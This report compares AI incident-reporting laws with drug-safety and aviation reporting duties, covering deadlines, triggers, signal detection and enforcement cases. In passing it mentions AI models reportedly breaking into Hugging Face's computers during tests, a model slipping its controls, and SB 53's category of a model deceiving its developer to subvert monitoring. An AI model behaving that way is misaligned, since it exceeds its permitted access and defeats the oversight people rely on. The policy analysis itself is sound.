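# Reporting duties for AI incidents compared with drug-safety and aviation reporting

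## What an incident-reporting duty is

An incident-reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about a defined kind of event within a set time. Drug makers, airlines and nuclear plants have had such duties for decades, and since 2025 the European Union and California have placed them on some developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The case for these duties starts with what testing misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, observed that even perfectly designed safety policies will let some serious harm through, so someone has to find out what goes wrong after release.

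Who must report an incident, and to whom, varies by field. If a patient in the United States dies and the doctor suspects a medicine, a manufacturer that learns of the death must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator. The doctor and the family may also report it, but usually no law requires them to. If two airliners pass too close to each other over Europe and land safely, the crew must report the event even though nobody was harmed, and the airline must pass it on to the national aviation authority. In AI, OpenAI disclosed that its models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests in July 2026. The new AI laws require a developer to report such a break-in only if it fits one of the few kinds of event they list, and it is not obvious whether it does.

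Much of the vocabulary for comparing such arrangements comes from Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The two researchers wanted to know what AI could borrow from older industries. From 11 earlier articles they drew up a list of 22 safety-critical industries, and they kept the nine whose reporting systems had good public documentation, took reports from at least two kinds of reporter and did not exist mainly for emergency response. The nine were nuclear power, civil aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, all studied in the United States. The literature on these industries gave them seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ:

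- the goal of the system
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what happens after the report arrives

They then sorted 28 working systems from seven of the nine industries along these dimensions. They left out healthcare and workplace safety because reporting there was too decentralised to classify.

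Wei and Heim hand-picked their cases and did not try to measure which designs reduce harm or whether the benefits exceed the costs. Their pharmaceutical entries cover patients, doctors, vaccines and medical devices but leave out the drug manufacturer's own duty to report, which is arguably the closest parallel to a duty on AI developers.

### The four parts of a duty

The seven dimensions do not include deadlines, probably because many of the systems are voluntary and have none. A legal duty, however, needs a trigger, a deadline with a defined starting point, a recipient, and a consequence for failing to report.

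The trigger is the legal test an event must meet before anyone has to report it. In the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the trigger is a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four listed kinds of harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the test is too easy to meet, the authority receives too many reports of little use. If it is vague, companies find ways to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers, under unclear rules on which defect documents they had to hand over, denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One of the companies later recalled vehicles for the defect in question.

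A narrow exemption can do similar damage. Some US states excused companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies kept quiet about thefts that included the encryption key. In a 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite, Kesari found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends heavily on when it starts. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, the law's term for the few kinds of event that a developer must report. The developer has 24 hours if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Suppose that a monitoring tool flags odd behaviour on Monday, an engineer works out on Thursday that a model has slipped its controls,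 and the company's lawyers conclude a week later that this meets the statutory definition. Any of these could count as the moment of discovery, and the definitions in SB 53 do not cover that term. The company also has a good deal of control over when its lawyers reach a conclusion.

A short deadline means a report is due when little is known about the incident. The usual remedy is to report in stages, with a brief notice first and the findings later. The AI Act allows an incomplete initial report, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it learns more.

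The recipient of a report can be a regulator with power to act on it, or a body that can't punish anyone. SB 53 sends reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally deals with emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, while the state's Attorney General enforces the law. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority. Having too many recipients is also a problem. Wei and Heim point to cybersecurity, where 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. By contrast, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single point of contact for reports of anything from ecological damage to railway accidents, and it routes them to the right agency.

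A reporting duty also needs a penalty for failing to report, or it is only a request. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, but most AI rules elsewhere have no such backing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent were in binding law. Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes what firms do beyond filing reports. Kesari also found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

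### Hazards, near misses and harm events

The trigger for a reporting duty has to specify whether it covers hazards, near misses or only harm events. Wei and Heim define a hazard as a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. A model that can write working attack code is a hazard even if no outsider can access it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Their example is a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user and that social media platforms remove before it spreads. A harm event is one that does cause harm, such as attackers using a cyberweapon that an AI system generated.

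A harm event tends to have a victim who may complain, but a hazard comes to light only if someone looks for it, through evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). In practice, a duty to report hazards would therefore fall on whoever does the testing.

Near misses are valuable mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. It is unknown whether the ratios for AI are similar. How to count AI incidents is also unsettled. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many.

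Both AI laws nevertheless focus on harm that has already happened. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

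Dixon and Frase, whose work Sidhu and colleagues discuss, argue for a much wider duty, with mandatory reporting of every incident, including near misses. Supporters of a wide duty add that seemingly trivial harms may be severe in total. The objection is that it would burden reporters and the officials who must read all the reports. This is a serious objection to a legal duty with penalties, but a weaker one to a voluntary reporting channel.

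### Mandatory or voluntary, open or anonymous

Reporting is mandatory when a government or other authority requires it and can penalise those who fail to report. It is voluntary when there is no formal consequence for not reporting, though the system may offer benefits in return, such as technical help or access to information. Older industries tend to require reports of severe harm and leave much of the rest voluntary.

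The most commonly cited model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which US aviation workers have filed more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, so that reporters don't have to report directly to the agency that could punish them.

The aviation scheme has proved difficult to copy. The US railway regulator set up a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers might also hold back, since they compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models.

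Systems also differ in who knows the reporter's name. In an open system, everyone who receives the report can see who made it. In a confidential system only some trusted people know, and in an anonymous one only the reporter does. Anonymity helps people who fear for their jobs, but it prevents investigators from asking them follow-up questions. Anonymity also makes little sense for a company under a legal duty, because the authority could not tell whether the company had complied. The mandatory systems for companies that Wei and Heim examined were mostly open or confidential. SB 53 leans towards confidentiality because Cal OES knows which developer has reported, but the reports are exempt from requests under California's public records law.

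### Learning and accountability

Reporting can serve two different purposes. One is learning from past incidents to prevent future ones. The other is accountability, which means holding someone responsible for harm through corrective orders or penalties and deterring others from the same carelessness.

Incident reports can serve learning or accountability, and the two purposes call for different systems. If a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong height, the best report for learning is one the pilot writes that evening, with the mistake in it, but that report is also evidence against the pilot. A system built for learning therefore encourages many reports, including trivial ones, and protects the people who make them. It may place the reports with an agency that cannot fine anyone, and share the lessons widely. A system built for accountability requires names, facts that will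 stand up to challenge and a regulator able to act on them, and it can ignore small matters. If one channel serves both purposes, the prospect of a fine may discourage candid reports.

Wei and Heim conclude that systems with both goals are rare in practice, and that a government wanting both may have to build separate systems. The tension between the goals is real, but the evidence that few systems combine them is weaker than it appears. Wei and Heim rely on earlier work for that claim, and their own classification cannot test it because it assigns each system a single goal. They acknowledge that the two goals may not exclude each other in every real system. Their table also suggests some overlap, since it classes two FAA programmes for employees as learning systems but lists regulatory action among the steps that may follow a report.

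Institutions can also be separated from one another. Chatzipanagiotis proposes bringing aviation's principles into the AI Act by separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigators, and *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses the proposal. The argument is that unless operators, regulators and investigators are distinct bodies, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

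SB 53 does not fit neatly under either purpose. In its findings, the California Legislature mentions accountability, but it says timely incident reports are needed so that authorities learn promptly of emerging dangers and can respond. This purpose is closer to raising an alarm than to drawing safety lessons or prosecuting. Wei and Heim set emergency response aside because it calls for sharply different designs, so their framework is a less certain guide to a law like SB 53.

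### Whom the AI laws address

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses a system professionally. It covers providers that sell into the EU wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its reporting duties concern high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. High-risk systems are those in uses or products that the Act lists as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights, and reports about them go to national authorities. Models with systemic risk are the most capable of those that can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, but their deployers have no such duty, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*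 (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the main high-risk obligations to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

California's law is narrower. It binds frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million have extra obligations, but all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Only the European law therefore covers a small firm that sells software for screening job applicants in Paris.

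## Drug makers' duty to report adverse events

AI reporting duties are too new for anyone to know how companies will behave under them over the long run, but researchers have had decades to measure what drug makers report and how late.

The drug makers' duty grew out of thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal began to sell in 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations, mostly of the limbs, in more than 10,000 babies. Each doctor saw only a few cases, and no authority was responsible for compiling them. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, less than two weeks after a warning from Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician who had tracked down a cluster of cases himself.

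The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data and never approved the drug. Congress still tightened the law with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it and to keep reporting to the FDA on experience with it afterwards. Britain set up the Yellow Card, a voluntary reporting scheme for doctors, in 1964. The European Economic Community's first directive on medicines followed in 1965, but it dealt with permission to sell them, and common reporting deadlines for companies came only in the 1990s.

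### What a company must report in the United States

The current US rule for drugs already on sale dates from 1985 and appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. The company that holds a drug's approval must report every adverse event that is both serious and unexpected as soon as possible, and within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. The duty covers events in the US and abroad, and information from any source, including studies, journal articles and unpublished papers.

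An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital admission or a longer hospital stay, a lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. Other important medical events can also qualify if, in a doctor's judgement, the patient may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The rule gives convulsions that do not lead to admission as one example. An event is life-threatening only if, as it actually happened, it put the patient at immediate risk of death. An allergic reaction that might have killed in a more severe form does not count, so the definition leaves out much of what other industries would call a near miss.

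An event is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form of it. If the label mentions hepatitis and a patient develops hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue), the event is unexpected because it is more severe, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. Once the company adds an event to the label, further cases of it no longer need an urgent 15-day report.

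The rule defines an adverse event as one associated with the use of a drug "whether or not considered drug related", so the company's own view of the cause does not matter. The definition includes overdoses, abuse, withdrawal symptoms and cases in which the drug failed to work. This is sensible because one case can seldom settle whether a drug was responsible, and the company would otherwise decide the question despite having the most to lose if it was. The company also gets some legal protection, because a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm and the company remains free to deny it.

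As an exception, an event from a study that a company runs after approval needs a 15-day report only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. Studies record every illness their participants get, and many are unrelated to the treatment.

Most adverse events not covered by the 15-day rule go into periodic reports. For the first three years after a drug's approval, the company files these quarterly, within 30 days of the end of each quarter. After that, it files them yearly, within 60 days of the approval anniversary. Each report contains the individual cases, an analysis of the 15-day reports from the same period and a list of actions the company has taken in response, such as changing the label. The company must keep its adverse event records for ten years.

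The reporting form has dozens of fields, down to the lot number and expiry date of the medicine. Very little of this is necessary for a report to count, however. Under the international guideline on safety data known as ICH E2D, which regulators and industry wrote together, a report is valid once it has four items:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- a suspect drug
- an adverse event

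A patient counts as identifiable without a name if the report gives an age, a sex or a set of initials. Because the threshold is low, a company cannot postpone a report on the grounds that the details are incomplete. It must investigate and send follow-up reports within 15 days of receiving any new information.

### Clinical trials

The American rules differ for drugs still in trials, because these drugs have no label and their users are a known, closely watched group. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (IND stands for "investigational new drug") requires the sponsor of a trial to tell the FDA of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction within seven calendar days of first receiving the information. For other serious and unexpected reactions, the limit is 15 calendar days from the day the sponsor determines that the case qualifies. The sponsor must also send the 15-day reports to all the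 doctors taking part in its trials of the drug.

In a clinical trial, the sponsor should report an event only if some evidence suggests that the drug caused it. A single case is enough when the condition is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as certain severe skin reactions are. For common conditions, the evidence has to come from comparing groups of patients. One heart attack in a trial of elderly patients means little, but the sponsor would have to tell the FDA if there were 18 among patients on the drug and five among those on a placebo.

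The trial rules also require sponsors to report hazards, even when no patient has been harmed. A sponsor must report findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, such as signs that the drug causes cancer, whether or not the sponsor did the testing itself.

Requiring evidence of cause has not kept out weak reports. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016) studied urgent trial reports sent to the FDA's cancer-drug office, where they worked. The office received an average of about 17,700 such reports a year between 2006 and 2014. The team judged only 22 of a random sample of 160 to be informative. Sponsors risk much more by withholding a real report than by sending a doubtful one, so some uninformative reports are probably unavoidable.

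### The European rules and the reform of 2026

In the EU, Directive 2001/83/EC requires a company to report every serious suspected adverse reaction, wherever in the world it occurs, within 15 days after the day it learns of the event. The company has 90 days to report non-serious suspected reactions that occur in the EU. These duties cover expected reactions too, so a company must still report a serious reaction within 15 days even if it is already listed on the drug's label.

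European duties to report suspected reactions differ little in practice from American duties to report adverse events, although "adverse event" is the broader term. European guidance treats a doctor or patient who contacts the company unprompted as suspecting the drug unless they state otherwise, and that suspicion stands even if the company disagrees.

All these reports go to EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs for the regulators of the European Economic Area (EEA). Doctors and patients can instead report to their national authority, which has the same 15 or 90 days to forward the report. A company files each report only once, because EudraVigilance automatically sends it to the other bodies that need it. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the system rerouted about 290,000 company reports on marketed drugs to national authorities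 in 2025 and forwarded about 660,000 reports to the World Health Organization.

The EU is replacing the law behind these provisions. On 3 December 2026 it published a reform of its medicines law, Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026) lists Directive 2001/83/EC among the laws being replaced. The new acts enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. The existing rules apply until then, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026). The compromise text on which the new directive is based keeps both the 15-day and the 90-day limit, and also requires certain wholesalers to tell the company immediately about any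 suspected reaction they hear of.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, drug on sale | Serious and unexpected event, whatever its cause | 15 calendar days | Company's first receipt of the information |
| US, drug on sale | Most other events | Quarterly for three years, then yearly | End of the quarter or year |
| US, drug in trials | Unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction | 7 calendar days | Sponsor's first receipt of the information |
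| US, drug in trials | Other serious and unexpected suspected reaction | 15 calendar days | Sponsor's decision that the case qualifies |
| EU, drug on sale | Serious suspected reaction, anywhere in the world | 15 days | Day on which the company learns of the event |
| EU, drug on sale | Non-serious suspected reaction within the EU | 90 days | Day on which the company learns of the event |

### One report, day by day

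Suppose a company sells an arthritis drug in the United States and the EU. The FDA approved it on 1 October 2024, and the label mentions raised liver enzymes but nothing worse. On Tuesday 3 March 2026, a doctor in Ohio calls the company's sales representative about a delivery and mentions that a 61-year-old patient on the drug is in hospital with liver failure.

That remark already contains the four items, so the company counts as aware from 3 March, even though nobody in its safety department has heard of the case. Under European guidance, the deadline starts when any of the company's staff, including sales representatives, has the necessary information. Drug companies therefore train their sales staff to pass on such remarks at once.

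The representative enters the case in the company's system on Friday 6 March. On Monday 9 March a safety officer classes it as serious, because the patient is in hospital, and as unexpected, because liver failure is more severe than anything on the label. A company physician learns that the patient drinks heavily and doubts that the drug caused the liver failure. The company can include the physician's opinion in its report, but it must still send the report.

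The report must reach the FDA's database by Wednesday 18 March. If the deadline ran from the safety officer's decision instead, the company would have until 24 March, or later if a holiday delayed that decision. The company must also send the case to EudraVigilance by 18 March, because the European rule covers serious reactions in other countries. On Monday 30 March the hospital sends liver biopsy results, and the company has until 14 April to file a follow-up.

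If the American label already listed liver failure, the case would go in the quarterly report for January to March, due on 30 April, but the European deadline would still be 18 March. If the representative worked for a separate distributor named on the label, the distributor could meet its own duty by passing the case to the approval holder within five calendar days, by 8 March. The approval holder would then have 15 days to report it, until 23 March at the latest.

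### How a pile of reports becomes a signal

The Ohio case does not prove that the drug caused the patient's liver failure, because the patient drank, but it is useful when combined with other reports. Regulators search their databases for signals, meaning information about a possible adverse reaction that warrants further investigation. They can calculate whether liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug, but not how often the drug causes it, because the databases do not record how many people took the drug without trouble.

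The simplest measure of this is the proportional reporting ratio. Take an invented database with 400 reports about the arthritis drug and 100,000 about all other drugs:

| | Liver failure | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 12 of the 400 reports on the arthritis drug, or 3 per cent, and 600 of the 100,000 reports on other drugs, or 0.6 per cent. The ratio of the two percentages is 5.

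Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) introduced the method in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios for Signal Generation from Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reports*. They suggested three conditions for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The arthritis drug meets all three, with 12 cases and a chi-squared value of about 34. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals when they applied the conditions to 15 newly marketed drugs in the British Yellow Card database. About 70 per cent were reactions doctors already knew of, 13 per cent probably came from the illness under treatment, and the remaining 17 per cent needed a closer look.

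The ratio is calculated from reports, which depend on what people send in, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that patients on the drug are five times as likely to suffer liver failure. Some distortions in reporting cancel out. If doctors reported half as many events of every kind for the arthritis drug, the table would show 6 liver failures in 200 reports, and the ratio would still be 5. But if a television programme about the drug and liver damage doubled the liver failure reports to 24 and left the rest unchanged, the ratio would rise to 9.7 even if no more patients had fallen ill.

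The comparison group can also distort the ratio. Suppose that one older drug, known for causing liver damage, accounts for 400 of the 600 liver failures and 2,000 of the 100,000 reports in the bottom row. Without that drug, liver failure's share of the remaining reports falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the ratio for the arthritis drug rises to nearly 15. Statisticians call this masking, because the older drug's reports obscured part of the signal. The large number of reports on COVID-19 vaccines made masking a practical concern, and EMA lists a study of that effect among its recent work on methods.

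Regulators now mostly use refinements of the same idea. EMA uses the closely related reporting odds ratio, and the FDA uses a statistical method that shrinks ratios based on only a few cases. Reviewers then apply medical judgement to the candidate signals and dismiss most of them. EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, about two thirds of them from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from the scientific literature. It closed three quarters without further action and sent 33 to its committee on medicine safety. The committee took up 60 signals that year, including 27 from national authorities. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to changes in the information for doctors and patients, 12 needed nothing beyond routine monitoring and 21 were still under assessment. The remaining signal, which concerned a chikungunya vaccine and hospital admissions among elderly people,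 led to a full review of the vaccine.

Companies have contributed little to this last stage. In a pilot scheme that ran from February 2018 to December 2025, drug makers monitored EudraVigilance themselves and notified regulators of 61 signals in separate filings. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one. The EU dropped the requirement for such filings in 2025. The pilot's results suggest that analysis is better done by someone who sees every firm's reports and has no product at stake, although companies may have taken their stronger findings to regulators by other routes. Companies' case reports remain just as important, because they make up most of the database that regulators search.

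### How much goes unreported, and how late the rest arrives

A company can report only the adverse reactions it learns about, and most are never reported to anyone. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had identified reactions by a more thorough method, such as searching hospital records, and then checked how many of them doctors had reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 per cent.

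The review found only modest evidence that doctors report serious reactions more reliably than trivial ones. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80 per cent for serious or severe reactions, against 95 per cent for all reactions. In hospital studies of serious or severe reactions, the median was still 95 per cent, and in studies of one particular severe reaction to one particular drug, it was 85 per cent. The underlying studies differ a great deal in method and many are small, so the 94 per cent figure is better read as "the large majority" than as a constant, and multiplying the number of reports by 16 would not give a reliable total.

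Newer work has mostly asked why health professionals underreport adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review of the reasons they give and included 65 studies. In more than four fifths of the studies, the belief that only serious reactions need reporting was a factor. Procrastination and lack of interest were about as common. A legal duty on manufacturers does not address these factors, because they prevent reporting before the company hears of the event. Wei and Heim point to a single system with different forms for different groups as one way to collect reports from more people, as the FDA does for doctors, patients and companies through its MedWatch programme.

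EMA processed 1,765,581 reports on marketed drugs in 2025, of which about 642,000 concerned events in the EEA. Companies sent 86 per cent of the reports. Patients in the EEA were the original source of 113,300, 11 per cent fewer than in 2024. One patient's case can generate several reports, through follow-ups or because different companies report the same event. EMA's staff assessed more than 200,000 pairs of suspected duplicates during the year. The FDA receives about two million reports a year.

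Delays in reporting the events that companies do know about are easier to measure, because each report carries the date on which the company received the information. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected events that manufacturers sent between January 2004 and June 2014, and compared this date with the date the FDA received each report. About 10 per cent had missed the 15-day limit, and some 40,000 of the late reports concerned patients who had died.

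Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than reports of other serious events. In many cases this may well be because companies take longer to verify a death, but the rule makes no allowance for that, and follow-up reports are meant for verification. The study could not observe motives. It also could not detect companies that never filed a report or that recorded a later date of receipt than the true one, so 10 per cent probably underestimates how often companies broke the rule. The researchers suggested that doctors and patients report directly to the FDA instead of to the manufacturer.

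The European figures for 2025 are in a similar range. Companies met their two deadlines for 80.4 to 96.9 per cent of reports, depending on the deadline, and national authorities met theirs for 70.7 to 86.0 per cent. The authorities have no commercial reason to delay, yet they were late more often, which suggests that much lateness is due to workload and procedure. But EMA counts from the date of the most recent information in a report, so if a company held back a first report until a new detail came in, the figures would not include the delay before that detail.

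A company can meet the reporting deadline with a report that is close to useless for finding out what happened. Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2016) studied reports of serious events that the FDA received in 2014, and found that manufacturers' reports were much less likely to include basic details, such as the patient's age and the date of the event, than reports sent directly to the agency.

Since December 2025, EMA has automatically notified everyone who files reports, including national authorities, of how well they meet the deadlines. This mild measure is probably appropriate for ordinary lateness.

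### What happens to companies that stay silent

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep the required records or make the required reports. This is a drastic power, because it would end the drug's sale even to patients who depend on it. Failure to report is also a federal crime. A conviction does not require proof of intent, but the maximum sentence rises from one year in prison to three if the offender meant to defraud or mislead.

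The best-known cases under these powers concern information that companies withheld entirely. Prosecutors have not used the powers against companies for the thousands of reports that arrive a week late.

Eli Lilly began selling Oraflex, an arthritis drug, in the United States in the spring of 1982 and withdrew it that August after reports of deaths, many of them in Britain. In August 1985 the company pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanour counts, after the government accused it of failing to tell the FDA of four deaths and six illnesses among patients who had taken the drug. It was fined $25,000, because the law then allowed no more than $1,000 per count. A former chief medical officer, William Shedden, pleaded no contest to 15 counts and paid $15,000. Lilly's fine was trivial for a company of its size, and lawsuits by patients and their families cost it more.

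Congress later allowed courts to fine offenders up to twice what they gained or what their victims lost, which led to larger fines. In July 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to three misdemeanour counts and agreed to pay $3 billion in all, at the time the largest health-fraud settlement in American history. Most of the money related to the illegal promotion of other drugs and to pricing. The reporting count concerned Avandia, a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart problems. According to the Justice Department, the company left safety data out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007, including data from two heart-safety studies it had carried out in response to European regulators' concerns. The criminal fine for this count was $242.6 million.

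The Avandia offence was leaving studies out of the routine reports, which are supposed to bring together what the company knows. A company could have filed every 15-day alert on time and still committed it. The missing studies were also far more informative than any number of single cases, because people who take the drug often have heart disease already, and a doctor who sees a diabetic patient have a heart attack has little reason to suspect the medicine.

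European penalties have looked severe on paper. For medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, the European Commission can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its EU turnover. For medicines with a national authorisation, each member state sets its own penalties, and the compromise text of the new directive keeps this arrangement.

The first real test came in 2012, when British inspectors found that Roche had collected some 80,000 reports through a support programme for patients in the United States and had never assessed whether they contained suspected adverse reactions. The reports went back to 1997 and included 15,161 deaths. Many of the patients had cancer and may have died of it, but Roche had not assessed which deaths might have another cause. In October 2012, at the Commission's request, EMA opened an infringement procedure covering 19 medicines. A year later it concluded that the overlooked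 reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for any of them. The Commission closed the procedure in 2017 without imposing a fine.

Roche said in its defence that it had not withheld anything on purpose, and patients seem not to have been harmed. But nobody could have known that in advance, and the law punishes a company for failing to check reports, whatever a later check finds. The procedure took five years. A company weighing the cost of a proper safety department against the chance of a European fine would have found little in the case to worry about, apart from the publicity and having to review 80,000 old reports under the regulator's supervision.

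## Aviation's mandatory and voluntary reporting

A drug maker's duty to report begins when a patient is harmed. Aviation also collects reports of events that harmed nobody, some required by law and others submitted through voluntary systems that protect the people who report. The best-known voluntary system, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), was created in response to a crash like one that another airline's pilots had narrowly avoided a few weeks earlier.

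### The warning that did not reach TWA

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was heading for Washington National Airport when heavy snow stopped landings there, and the captain diverted to Dulles. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a controller cleared the plane for its approach while it was still 44 miles out, without stating an altitude. The captain took 1,800 feet from the approach chart as the lowest altitude allowed, and the first officer began to descend. That altitude was safe only much closer to the airport, and the minimum where they were flying was 3,400 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down, discussed it with the crew and concluded that the clearance had overridden it. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

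Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, but missed the mountain and landed. The pilots discovered their error when they went over the chart afterwards, then reported it through an internal programme United had started that January. The programme let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment.

United then looked into the matter, according to the NTSB's 1975 accident report. Its representative spoke to the Dulles control tower and understood that controllers would give this clearance only about 30 miles out and would follow such flights on radar when they had time. United saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, but it sent its own pilots a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. Other airlines did not receive the notice, and controllers cleared Flight 514 from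 44 miles out.

In its account, the FAA concedes that the crash might have been avoided if United's findings had been shared more widely. Limited sharing was only part of the problem, because the FAA already knew of the underlying confusion. In 1967, the US Air Force had questioned the rules on altitude in approach clearances. TWA itself wrote to the FAA in July 1970 and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study and sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December, then cancelled the notice six months later. The NTSB named the crew's descent as the probable cause and the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing factor.

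Witnesses at the inquiry also testified that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and they asked for a reporting system that gave immunity. The FAA announced one in May 1975. It soon recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*) would discourage people from trusting it, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

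### What American law requires

Compulsory reporting continues alongside ASRS. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires an aircraft's operator, usually the airline, to notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and by the fastest means available. An accident is an event between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Serious injuries include most broken bones and any injury requiring more than 48 hours in hospital. Damage confined to a single engine does not count as substantial.

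The operator must give the same immediate notice of listed incidents, several of which need not involve any harm. These include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls and the loss of more than half of the cockpit's electronic displays. An airline must also notify the NTSB if one of its planes lands on a taxiway or the wrong runway, or if a crew had to follow an automatic collision warning to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft.

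The rule sets no deadline in hours for this notice, and the operator must include details such as the aircraft's position only if they are available. A written report on an accident is due within 10 days, with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to write one. For an incident, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB requests one. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and all recordings, and may move wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public.

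The list is precise, which makes it easy to apply, but it has gaps. A crew that descends too early, misses a mountain and lands safely, as the United crew did in 1974, still does not have to report it to the NTSB.

Manufacturers have a separate duty to report to the FAA under section 21.3 of the federal aviation regulations, part of the FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. It applies to companies that hold the FAA's approval for an aircraft design or for certain parts. These companies must report a failure, malfunction or defect in their products if they determine that it has caused one of 13 listed occurrences, such as an engine failure, a fire caused by faulty equipment or a significant defect in the aircraft's main structure. They must also report a defect that could cause one of these occurrences if the product has already left their quality system. They need not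 report problems that came from improper maintenance or use, or that someone else has already reported to the FAA.

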